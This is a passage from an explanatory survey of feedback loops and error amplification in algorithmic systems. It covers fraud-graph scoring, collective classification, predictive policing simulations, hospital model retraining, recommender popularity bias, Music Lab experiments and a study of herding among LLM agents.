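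Ben and Carla each gain 14.3 points, although neither has done anything. That would be enough to flag Ben, whose own evidence gives him 60 points against a threshold of 70. Anna's score rises by more than twice the original mistake, because her false points raise her neighbours' scores, which in turn raise hers.

### Highly connected nodes

A node with many links can spread an error much further, depending on how the software sets the weights. Suppose 100 people live in a hostel, and each is linked only to the node for the hostel's address. If every node takes a plain average of its neighbours' scores, each resident makes up only 1% of the hostel's average, while the hostel makes up all of each resident's. With α = 0.8, a false 10-point flag on one resident adds less than 0.2 points to each of the others and 28 points in total. The same flag on the address adds 22.2 points to every resident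 and 2,250 points in total.

Balanced weights prevent this by dividing the hostel's influence among its residents. A false flag on the address then adds 50 points in total, of which each resident receives only 0.2. But suspicion from all the residents now adds up at the hostel. If each resident has a single point of evidence, the hostel's score rises to 222, compared with 2.2 under plain averaging. A landlord or doctor could look suspicious simply for having many clients.

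Passing on a fixed share of the error per link is worse, because the total sent out rises with the number of links. At 10% per link, a hub with 100 neighbours sends out ten times its own error. Each neighbour then sends back 10% of what it received, so the hub gets back an amount equal to its original error in the next round, and the running total grows without limit.

TITAN uses averages, which makes central nodes influential. Most alerts, which connect incidents to files and addresses, start at a neutral score of 0.5 so that the system does not label too aggressively. Links also expire. In the published settings, links between alerts and internet addresses last at most 12 hours, and those between alerts and files last a week.

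Unlike the basic version, TITAN keeps scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 fixed and, in each round, replaces every other node's score with the average of its neighbours' scores. This preserves incorrect labels as well as correct ones. If a cluster's only fixed label is wrong, repeated averaging will eventually spread that label to the whole cluster. Having many reliable fixed labels reduces this risk, and on average TITAN starts with 58% of the items it scores labelled benign and 3% labelled malicious.

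Freitas and Gharib report that 99% of the threats TITAN helped to stop automatically were real, according to customers' feedback and reviews by security experts. TITAN's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed threats and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 on items held back for testing. Some of the test labels came from other detection software, or from scores that pooled several organisations' alerts, so the test could miss an error that those sources shared.

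### Yes-or-no flags and the reproduction number

Many systems pass on decisions instead of scores. An account is either closed or open, and its closure may count against other accounts that share a payment card. The reproduction number, R, then plays the part that α plays for scores. If one wrong flag directly causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. The average number of wrong flags in the whole cascade, including the original, is

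1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Suppose a wrongly flagged person has ten contacts, and each contact has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged as a result. Each wrong flag then causes an average of 0.5 more (R = 0.5), and the average cascade contains two wrong flags, including the first. If the chance is 9%, R is 0.9 and the average cascade contains ten, so a rise of four percentage points makes the average cascade five times as large.

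Cascade sizes vary widely around these averages. Even when R is 0.9, about 39% of wrong flags cause no others, while a few cause dozens, and the standard deviation of cascade size is about 29. An agency that traced a handful of its mistakes might find only small cascades and conclude that errors hardly spread.

The formula no longer works when R is 1 or above. In an unlimited population the average cascade would be infinite, and in a real one a cascade stops when it runs out of people to flag. Some cascades still die out early by chance. With ten contacts at 15% each, R is 1.5, and about 37% of cascades die out this way. The others reach a large part of the network.

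The formula also assumes that everyone the error reaches has ten new contacts. If people have ten contacts in total, only nine are new, because one passed on the error. At 9% per contact, each later flag then causes an average of 0.81 others, and the average cascade shrinks from ten flags to 5.7. It shrinks further if people share contacts, as members of a household do. But two flagged contacts may push someone over a threshold when one would not, which can speed up a cascade inside a close group.

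Uneven numbers of links have a larger effect. Suppose 90% of people have five contacts and 10% have 55, so the average is still ten. If links form at random, 55% of them lead to a well-connected person, and someone reached through a link has 31.5 further contacts on average. If an error has a 5% chance of spreading to each contact, R is almost 1.6, whereas multiplying the average of ten contacts by 5% gives only 0.5. To estimate R, an agency needs to know who its errors reach as well as how many links people have on average.

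Passing on a flag also discards information about uncertainty, since scores of 71 and 99 become the same flag. Even so, passing on scores is not always better. Galstyan and Cohen (2007), in *Empirical comparison of "hard" and "soft" label propagation for relational classification*, compared the two methods on simulated and real networks and found that the better choice depended on the data.

### Why links improve accuracy

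Institutions have good reason to accept some of this risk, because links often carry real information. Fraudsters work in groups, and web pages tend to link to pages on similar topics. Collective classification uses such patterns to label all the nodes in a network together. A simple version first labels each node from its own features, then counts the labels of its neighbours and uses the counts to label it again. It repeats the last two steps until the labels stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

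Jensen, Neville and Gallagher (2004), in *Why Collective Inference Improves Relational Classification*, tested this approach on 1,243 yeast genes, linking genes whose proteins interact. The task was to predict which of 15 parts of the cell each gene belonged to. They trained models on nine-tenths of the genes and tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

| Information used for each gene | Number of features | Wrong predictions |
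|---|---|---|
| Its own functions | 13 | 44.6% |
| Also its neighbours' functions | 26 | 43.9% |
| Also the functions of genes two links away | 39 | 45.5% |
| Its own functions and its neighbours' locations | 14 | 30.6% |
| Its own functions, and its neighbours' functions and locations | 27 | 33.7% |

Adding the neighbours' functions barely helped, but adding their locations, which the model partly had to infer, removed almost a third of the errors. Jensen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of quantities each model must estimate. A neighbour's location is a single feature that summarises much of the relevant information about that neighbour. Its predicted location also carries information from further away, because the prediction depends on the neighbour's own neighbours. A model that uses all the distant features directly must learn many more relationships from the same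 genes, and learns them less accurately.

In simulations on square grids, where each object was linked to the four around it, collective classification helped most when an object's own features were weak evidence of its label and neighbours tended to have the same label. When neighbours' labels were unrelated, it did as well as a model that ignored links. In the yeast data, its error was about the same with 50% of the labels known as with 90%. With only 10% known, the error rose to 36%, still lower than that of the models without collective classification.

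These results show that links can reduce the total number of errors, but the remaining errors may fall on connected people. Welfare labels also differ from yeast labels because an agency's fraud findings depend partly on whom its model flags, while a gene's location doesn't depend on where a model leads biologists to look.

### Errors added by inference

A model may learn a correct rule about neighbours and still make mistakes because it has to guess the neighbours' labels. In *Bias/Variance Analysis for Relational Domains*, Neville and Jensen separated errors due to learning from errors due to inference, the process of guessing missing labels. They simulated networks of 250 nodes with hidden groups whose members tended to share a label and were more likely to be linked to one another. They recorded each model's predictions when it could see the true labels of all other nodes, then again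 when it knew only 0%, 30% or 60% of the labels. The additional error in the second test came from inference. For each type of network, they generated five test networks, trained five models on separate data for each and ran every model five times.

Inference errors differed between models. One model began with random labels and revised them repeatedly. When no labels were known and the hidden groups were large with few links, its answers varied widely from run to run. If a welfare agency used such a model, whether the software flagged a claimant could depend on the random starting labels. *Ensemble Learning for Relational Data* studies how combining several models can reduce this variation.

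Neville and Jensen found that another model's average prediction was wrong in networks with large groups and many links, even though the model had learned well from the training data. They suggest that it may have learned to give neighbours too much weight, so that the labels became all positive in some regions and all negative in others. Changing the training settings to limit the weights did not solve the problem.

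That model used belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes exchange messages about each other's likely labels. Each node's message leaves out what it has just received from the recipient. This ensures that no piece of evidence is counted twice in a network without cycles, but in a cycle, evidence can still return by another route.

The three lodgers form a cycle. Suppose the software blocks direct echoes but still passes on 40% of the points along each link. Anna's false 10 points then raise her score to 11.4 instead of 21.4. The extra 1.4 points are her own evidence, returned to her after travelling round the triangle in both directions. Ben's score rises by 6.0, with 4.3 points coming directly from Anna and 1.7 through Carla. The software treats these as two separate warnings about Ben, although both come from the same false record. More links create more such routes, and each route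 makes the software more confident without adding any evidence.

### Passing on only confident labels

One way to limit the spread of errors is to ignore uncertain labels at first. In *Cautious Collective Classification*, McDowell, Gupta and Aha (2009) tested a method that starts with only the neighbours' known labels. It then adds the most confident 10% of the predicted labels and relabels the nodes, repeats this with the most confident 20%, and continues until it uses them all. Predicted labels can change at any stage, so the method can correct early mistakes.

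They compared this and other cautious methods with less cautious versions on simulated networks of 250 nodes and on five real datasets, including scientific papers with citation links and university web pages. With 10% of labels known in the simulated networks, caution raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points when linked nodes were moderately alike, and by 9 to 12 points when they were very alike. The gain reached 20 points when a node's own features were weak predictors of its label. Wrong labels do the most damage under these conditions because the model relies heavily on neighbours. Caution made much less difference when half the labels were known.

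The cautious, staged method helped most at nodes with a moderate number of links. In simulated data, its average gain across different shares of known labels was 4.3 points at nodes with one or two links, 10.4 at those with six to ten, and 8.7 at those with 11 to 20. In one of the citation datasets, it gained 20.5 points for papers with three to five links but lost 8.3 points for papers with 11 to 20. When a node has many neighbours, a few wrong labels make little difference to the count, so leaving labels out may waste useful information. Ignoring the links altogether, the most cautious option, was seldom the best choice.

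McDowell and colleagues also changed how the models learned. Models are ordinarily trained with neighbours' true labels, so they may learn to give those labels too much weight when they are only predictions. The cautious alternative chooses the training settings by testing them on a separate network where the model has to predict the labels. In simulated networks with many links and no known labels, this raised the accuracy of belief propagation from 21.5% to 69.7%. With fewer links the gain was only 1.4 points, from 76.4% to 77.8%, which fits the explanation that short cycles cause much of the problem. The benefits were smaller on real data, where the training and test networks differed more. In most comparisons, the degree of caution mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

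None of these remedies would catch the false fraud finding about Anna, because they deal with uncertain predictions and the agency's files record the finding as an established fact. A cautious algorithm would therefore use it in the first round, before any of its own predictions. The agency could protect Ben by requiring his own evidence to reach the threshold before links could add to his score. His 60 points would then not be enough, and R for errors passed on through scores would fall to zero. But this rule would also lose much of the accuracy that links provide, because links help most when a person's own record contains little useful information.

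## Simulations with police, hospital and recommendation data

The proofs in the last two sections describe two patrol areas or a few linked people. A simulation can instead start from a city's crime records or two decades of hospital admissions and run a forecasting program on them repeatedly. The results often depend on how researchers assume officers, doctors or customers will respond.

### PredPol and Oakland's drug-crime records

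PredPol forecasts crime with a model adapted from the study of earthquake aftershocks. In the version that Ensign and colleagues describe, the forecast rate of crime in area r at time t is

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over the crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the effect then fades at a rate set by ω. Over all later time, each adds a total of θ crimes to the forecast. The formula has no term for patrols, so a crime that officers found because PredPol sent them there counts as much as one a resident phoned in.

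In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac published a simulation that ran a predictive policing algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. For comparison, they used a national health survey and census figures to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. According to Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), the estimates put drug use in many neighbourhoods throughout Oakland, while the recorded crimes came mostly from a few poorer, minority ones. The algorithm forecast crime mainly where police had already recorded it. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) reports that the software would have sent police to Black neighbourhoods at roughly twice the rate of White ones.

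That result needs no feedback loop, because the algorithm copied a bias already in the data. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added a loop by giving officers an extra 20% chance each day of discovering more crime in the places they were sent to. The forecast odds of crime in those places, relative to the rest of the city, then rose above their level in the first run. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% rather than measuring it in Oakland, so the run shows the direction of the effect but not how fast it would grow in a real police force.

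Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home. Lum added that the second run does not depend on the survey estimates, because the extra crimes discovered in targeted places would distort even representative crime data.

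### Rerunning PredPol with a correction

Ensign and colleagues used the same data and code to test whether their filter, which discards some discoveries from heavily patrolled areas, would work on PredPol itself. They compared the district with the most recorded incidents, 609, first with the runner-up and then with a randomly chosen district that had only seven. Police recorded 87 times as many incidents in the top district as in the random one, but the estimated gap in drug use is far smaller, at 3.69 incidents a day against 2.36, so the top district should receive 61.0% of patrols. Against the runner-up, it should receive 56.7%.

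On each simulated day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of records and forecast a crime rate for both districts. A random draw weighted by the forecasts then decided where police went. The team simulated a year of policing 300 times for each comparison. Without the filter, the patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct values. With the filter, they fluctuated around 56.7% and 61.0%. Adding crimes that residents reported did not remove the problem by itself, but the shares were again about right once the team filtered the discoveries.

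The correction fixed the average across runs, but individual runs were still noisy. A police force gets only one run, so it could not rely on the forecasts. The average was correct in the sense that it was proportional to Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use, which the simulation treated as the rate at which officers would find crime.

### Crimes that the public reports

Drug crime suits a study of feedback because police discover much of it themselves, but PredPol's customers mainly used the software for other offences. PredPol (2019) stated that its data came directly from victims of crimes such as burglary, robbery and assault. Upturn notes that burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles were the most common offences in a 2015 study co-written by company executives. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that police in Plainfield, New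 Jersey, used the program for vehicle theft, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary and gun crime. However, emails from 2012 and 2013 that reporters uncovered show a PredPol lobbyist offering San Francisco police forecasts of drug crime as well.

The makers of a rival program, HunchLab, left out drug crimes and prostitution because police priorities heavily influence those records. This should lower the loop gain, since a patrol in one street does little to change whether a burgled household in another calls the police. Lum replied that reports are biased too, because some communities call the police less than others. This is a good reason not to treat reports as an accurate map of crime, but it does not by itself show that the error will grow. If one district always reports 30% of its burglaries and another always reports 60%, the forecast will be wrong by the same factor every year, unless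 patrols change people's willingness to call.

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied this kind of error in a simulation based on surveys of crime victims in Bogotá, Colombia. They generated artificial crimes for each district and deleted the share that victims there would not have reported. The forecast hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting towards districts with more reporting, some of which had only medium crime. The simulation contained no patrols, so the whole error came from unequal reporting, which shows that residents' reports can be misleading even when they are outside data.

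### Comparing PredPol with simpler maps in Baltimore

Police chose hot spots from maps of past crime long before they had forecasting software such as PredPol, so it matters whether PredPol is worse than the older method. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two simple maps, one showing where recorded crime had been densest over the past month and the other using at least a year of records. The study ran all three on 300 days of real Baltimore crime records, starting in January 2019.

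The team ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings. They assigned either 40 or 400 officers, used either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and either included or left out reports from the public. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in the neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and four about 94%. When the team included public reports, people reported 40% of crimes, regardless of where the officers went.

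PredPol detected the largest average share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime. But over the 300 days, inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, six under the one-month map and three under the longer map. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate in six settings. PredPol might therefore have compared even better in a 30-day study, while three years of simulation might have reversed the ranking.

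The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used aggravated assaults, and towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues also found that bias sometimes fell for a while, then seemed likely to grow in the opposite direction, because real crime patterns changed during the year. The steady runaway feedback in the urn model depends on constant crime rates.

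Two assumptions limit the feedback loop in this simulation. Officers can discover only crimes already in the city's database, which Semsar and colleagues treat as complete although it is a product of past policing. And if each crime counts only once, the 40% reporting rate means the records of a neighbourhood saturated with officers can be at most 2.5 times as complete as those of a neighbourhood with none. The simulation uses the same reporting rate everywhere, so it omits the kind of error found in the Bogotá study. It also omits any effect of patrols on crime.

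### A hospital model that confirms its own mistakes

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records from an intensive care unit to simulate a loop like the one in the palliative care example. When the simulated clinicians accepted every prediction, the model's false positive rate kept growing as the model was updated.

A hospital could easily miss the problem, because it would check the model against outcomes that the model had influenced. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die under ordinary treatment. The model flags 70 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. If all 250 flagged patients receive palliative care and die, the hospital records 280 deaths, 250 of which the model predicted. The model then appears to have a false positive rate of zero instead of 20%, and to have caught 89% of deaths instead of 70%.

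The usual measure of accuracy, AUC (area under the curve), fails in the same way. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, every flagged patient dies and has a higher score than every recorded survivor. The recorded AUC is therefore at least 0.89, even if the true AUC is 0.75. AUC also does not depend on the threshold. If retraining raised every patient's score by 10 points, the hospital would flag more patients who were going to survive, but the ranking and the AUC would stay the same.

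In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) used about 31,000 records from a Boston intensive care unit to train and test a model that predicted death within 48 hours. They trained it on data from 1996 to 1998, retrained it each year until 2019 and tested it on the following year's patients. In most runs, they recorded every false positive as a death, which represents a worst case where nobody questions the model and its mistakes are always fatal.

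How fast the model deteriorated depended partly on its threshold and its size. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, had a slightly lower initial F1 score but led to a better AUC on average after 2002. At a false positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, because the network was flexible enough to learn the false labels. At 10%, there was no clear difference between the two models.

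Keeping old records diluted the errors. Suppose 90% of patients would survive and the model wrongly flags a fifth of them, so 18% of the new labels are false. If the hospital adds two new records for each original one, false labels make up 12% of the whole file, compared with 18% if it discards the original records. In the simulations, frequent retraining did no more harm than occasional retraining when the hospital kept all its data, but it did significantly more harm when a sliding window dropped older records.

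A recent test on real data supports keeping old records for a reason unrelated to feedback. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, retrained models that predict dangerously high blood sugar in 496 young people with diabetes. Models trained on all past data had an average AUC of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.60 to 0.61 for models trained only on the latest batch. No alerts changed the patients' outcomes, so feedback cannot explain the difference. Models that were never retrained scored 0.59 to 0.62, which suggests that freezing a model to avoid feedback can make its predictions less accurate.

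Adam and colleagues also relaxed their worst-case assumption that every false positive turns into a death. When a random half of the false positives no longer did, the model deteriorated less than when a stricter threshold halved the number of false positives. The stricter threshold removes only borderline mistakes, so the most confident ones still enter the training data. A reviewer who sometimes overrules confident predictions may therefore protect the next model as well as the patient. This benefit depends on the reviewer judging independently of the score, and Adam and colleagues warn that clinicians who see a prediction before giving their opinion may already be biased by it.

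Software that looks for mislabelled records was a weaker safeguard. On a dataset of credit applicants, none of the three methods tested found the flipped labels more often than chance. The most effective measure in the intensive care data was to retrain the model without any of the patients it had flagged. This removes the false death labels, but also many correct ones.

### When a correct alert spoils the data

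A model's correct predictions can also distort the data used to retrain it. If an alert leads doctors to save a dying patient, the hospital records a survivor who had all the signs of approaching death. The alert then looks like a false alarm, and a retrained model may learn that those signs are harmless. Adam and colleagues deliberately left this effect out. Akhil Vaid and colleagues studied it in 2023 with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They simulated models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care.

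ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports results for three scenarios. Two of them use specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag (100% minus the false positive rate).

| Scenario | Simulated loss |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a new mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
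| The hospital uses both models at the same time | Each cuts the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If a model with a specificity of 80% lost even a tenth of that specificity, its false positive rate would rise from 20% to 28%. Among 1,000 patients who were going to survive, that would mean 80 more false alarms.

In the second scenario, the mortality model's training data are contaminated before the model has influenced any patient, because the kidney model's alerts prevented some kidney injuries and, with them, some deaths. The team building the mortality model might not know about these effects. This is a version of the "undeclared consumers" problem that Sculley and colleagues described, except that the earlier model affects the new one through patients' records instead of a software connection.

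Running both models together causes errors even without retraining. Suppose the mortality model gives a patient a 40% risk of death at 8 a.m., partly because of failing kidneys. The kidney model flags the same patient, and doctors change the treatment, which lowers the risk to 25%. The mortality score is still 40%. If staff use it at noon to decide who gets closer monitoring, they may place this patient ahead of someone whose risk is really 35%. Both predictions were sound given the data available, but acting on the kidney model's warning made the mortality score wrong. Testing either model alone would not reveal this error, because it comes from one model's effect on the patient the other has scored.

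The obvious fix, recalculating the mortality score after the treatment changes, requires new data that may be too expensive or impractical to collect, according to University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting*. Vaid and colleagues recommended that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected, because most methods of correcting the data need this information. They also advised developers to simulate their retraining plans separately at each hospital. This is good advice because their results ranged widely, and a loss of 9% would call for very different decisions than a loss of 39%.

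### Recommendations and popularity

Recommendation systems can complete the feedback loop much faster than hospitals, because they may update after every few clicks. Mansoury and co-authors (2020), whose work Adam and colleagues (2022) review, connect this feedback with popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more than people's tastes would justify. Over time, the range of recommended items can narrow, and users' tastes can shift and become more alike.

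The same recommendation algorithm can enlarge or shrink an accidental lead, depending on how often users follow it. Suppose two songs are equally good, but one happens to have 60 plays and the other 40, and a music service always recommends the one with more. If half of all new plays follow the recommendation and listeners split the rest evenly, the leading song gets 75% of new plays, and its share of the total rises from 60% towards 75%. If only a tenth of new plays follow the recommendation, the leading song gets 55% of them, and its share falls towards 55%.

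The results of other simulations also depend on particular assumptions. On the platform that Pagan and colleagues simulated, for example, the shrinking group would have lost users more slowly if people who received no recommendation had been more patient.

Real ratings offer a partial check on such models. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani tried to separate the effect of recommendations from the ratings people would have given anyway. They found stronger bias in datasets built up over time by services that had a recommender from the start. That fits the feedback explanation, although these services may differ from others in many ways.

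### Which assumptions researchers have checked

Simulations can compare methods under identical conditions, as the Baltimore study did. However, the size of a simulated effect depends on quantities that researchers must measure in the real world, especially how often people act on a forecast and how much their actions change the records.

The largest check of real policing forecasts, Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino* (2021), analysed 5.9 million leaked PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties. The most heavily targeted areas tended to have higher proportions of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole. This agrees with the pattern in Lum and Isaac's first run, which was based on drug-crime records that customers seldom used. The analysis had no outside data on crime, so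 it cannot show how much of the pattern was error.

Evidence for the second run, in which patrols discover extra crime, is less clear. In the 11 police departments that supplied arrest data, Gizmodo found about the same arrest rate in predicted areas whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. On its own, this suggests a low loop gain. But almost every department refused to say when officers had followed the forecasts, so arrest rates may have stayed the same because patrols did not change. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which controlled where officers were sent, found more arrests in the hot spots PredPol chose than in those chosen by human analysts.

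In the hospital simulations, the assumption that most needs checking is that clinicians follow every prediction. Adam and colleagues reported in 2020 that false positives grew uncontrollably under this assumption, but the damage was smaller in their later runs when only some errors reached the records. Measurements from CHARTwatch, a warning system in a Toronto hospital, give a better idea of how much real alerts change the outcomes from which a model later learns.

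## Experiments in which people or AI models see earlier choices

In simulations, researchers have to assume how strongly people respond to what a system shows them. In experiments, they can measure the response by showing earlier choices to some participants and hiding them from others. A single trial of this kind can show that people follow the crowd, but not how much of the final result was luck, because the crowd's choices unfold only once.

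Parallel-worlds experiments run the same choice many times. Researchers randomly assign each new participant to one of several groups, called worlds, which all start with the same options and no earlier choices. Participants in an influence world see what earlier members of their world chose, while those in an independent world see only the options. Comparing the two kinds of world isolates the effect of feedback. The worlds start out alike, so if the influence worlds end up very different from one another, feedback must have preserved or enlarged chance differences.

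### Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They ran two experiments, each with eight influence worlds and one independent world. In the first, people in the influence worlds saw how often earlier members of their world had downloaded each song, but the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the most downloaded songs also appeared at the top of a list.

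Downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in every influence world than in the matching independent world. A song's share of downloads also varied more between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent world. Both effects were larger when the songs were sorted by popularity. Songs that did well in the independent world rarely failed in the influence worlds, and those that did badly rarely became hits, but almost any other result was possible. Even someone who knew listeners' tastes perfectly could not have predicted how well a song would do in a particular world.

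### When good songs recover

The effect of early luck faded to some extent. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split each Music Lab world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent world's. In 15 of the 16 influence worlds, the later ranking was closer to the independent one than the earlier ranking was. The later rankings matched it nearly as well as random samples from the independent world did.

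According to van de Rijt, an inferior option keeps its lead only if people go on choosing it at least as often as earlier people did. In one of his examples, only 15% of people would choose option A by themselves, but 95% of the first choosers happened to pick it. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's choices, 55% of them will choose A. That is still a majority, but A's lead shrinks, so the next people see a weaker signal. The loop gain is 0.5, because A's share is 80 points above the 15% baseline among the first choosers and 40 points above it among the later ones.

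Correction can still be slow, because the displayed totals include all the early choices. The total number of choices must quadruple to halve the error in the displayed share if the gain is 0.5, and must grow about a thousandfold if the gain is 0.9.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the displayed popularity of songs partway through an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the top song appeared to be the least popular and the bottom song the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt examined the 20 pairs of songs in which the swap had favoured the worse one, and found that the better song was regaining popularity in every pair.

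Neither experiment ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran another with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two environmental ideas. He gave about 93% of the starting votes to the option that fewer people preferred when they chose independently. In all seven cases, the majority eventually switched to the other option.

The result changed when he also showed participants only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the software recorded that choice automatically. Under these rules, the inferior option kept its majority in two of the seven cases. This design is closer to the policing urn, where officers cannot find crime in an area they don't visit.

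People may also fail to correct a mistake when the right answer is hard to see. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) studied questions with right and wrong answers. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a university news report on the work, describes groups of 10 to 14 people who answered 30 questions one after another. Seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate on average, but majorities were wrong more often. A copied answer adds a vote but no new evidence, so an early mistake can win a majority when independent voters would have outvoted it. In a second experiment, where 100 people answered each question, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but never recovered from a mistaken early majority on difficult ones.

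### The same experiment with AI models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Music Lab with 13 large language models from five developers. For each model, they ran one independent world with 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds with 720 agents each, half under weak influence and half under strong. That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Each agent was a separate use of the model, prompted with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music.

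The team used 48 newly generated songs to reduce the risk that a model had learned about them in training. Each agent saw all the titles and picked four, then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn. Agents saw the counts in both the weak-influence and strong-influence conditions, but the titles were in random order under weak influence and sorted with the most recommended first under strong influence. The agents exchanged no messages, unlike the teams of AI agents in which other researchers have planted errors.

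Two measures describe the results. The first, divergence, shows how far an influence world's recommendations are from independent judgement. If song i receives a share pᵢ of all recommendations in the influence world and qᵢ in the independent world, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where the sum runs over all 48 songs. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Before calculating it, Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song's count, to avoid dividing by zero. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, taken over all songs and all 28 pairs of worlds.

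An example with two songs shows why both divergence and unpredictability are needed. Suppose each song gets half the recommendations in the independent world, but one gets 80% in an influence world. The divergence is then 0.19. If the same song gets 80% in all eight influence worlds, unpredictability is zero, because feedback always exaggerates the same preference. If each song gets 80% in four worlds, the divergence is still 0.19, but unpredictability is 34 percentage points, and the winner depends on chance.

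All 13 models diverged from their independent judgements under both kinds of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people did in Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. The ratio was smaller under strong influence because sorting the list increased people's divergence much more than the models'. Results varied greatly between models. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far.

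Unpredictability also rose in every model. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between worlds, compared with 0.3 points between random halves of the independent world. The 2.4-point difference is large, since an equal share among 48 songs would be 2.1%. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable under strong influence.

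### Reasoning, capability and self-correction

Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and their unpredictability was nearly twice as high. Reasoning models could still be influenced, however, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in every record of its reasoning.

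More capable models also tended to herd less. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills. Under strong influence, the correlation between this ranking and divergence was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always diverged less. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which is not quite statistically significant with 13 models. The correlation between the ranking and unpredictability, measured relative to each model's independent world, was −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence.

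These comparisons do not show that reasoning or capability itself provides protection. Hashemi and colleagues could randomise what agents saw, but not which models could reason. The reasoning models also scored much higher on average, and the two groups overlapped too little to separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability. The team expects newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks, but warns that harder tasks and social pressure could make them more susceptible.

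The team also compared how well a song's popularity in an influence world was predicted by its share in the independent world and by its share among the first 30 agents in that same influence world. They measured this with correlation, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Population | Weak influence: independent world | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent world | Strong influence: first 30 |
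|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Under weak influence, people's independent taste predicted later popularity better than the first 30 choices did. With the models, the first 30 choices were on average the better predictor under both weak and strong influence. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, where later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and only 0.12 with choices in the independent world.

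The models also lacked the steady recovery that van de Rijt found in people. When Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations in half, the later half was sometimes closer to independent judgement and sometimes further from it. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. Better reasoning did not guarantee self-correction. However, after 720 agents, a loop with a gain just below 1 would look much like one that never corrects itself, and Hashemi and colleagues accept that correction might occur in longer runs.

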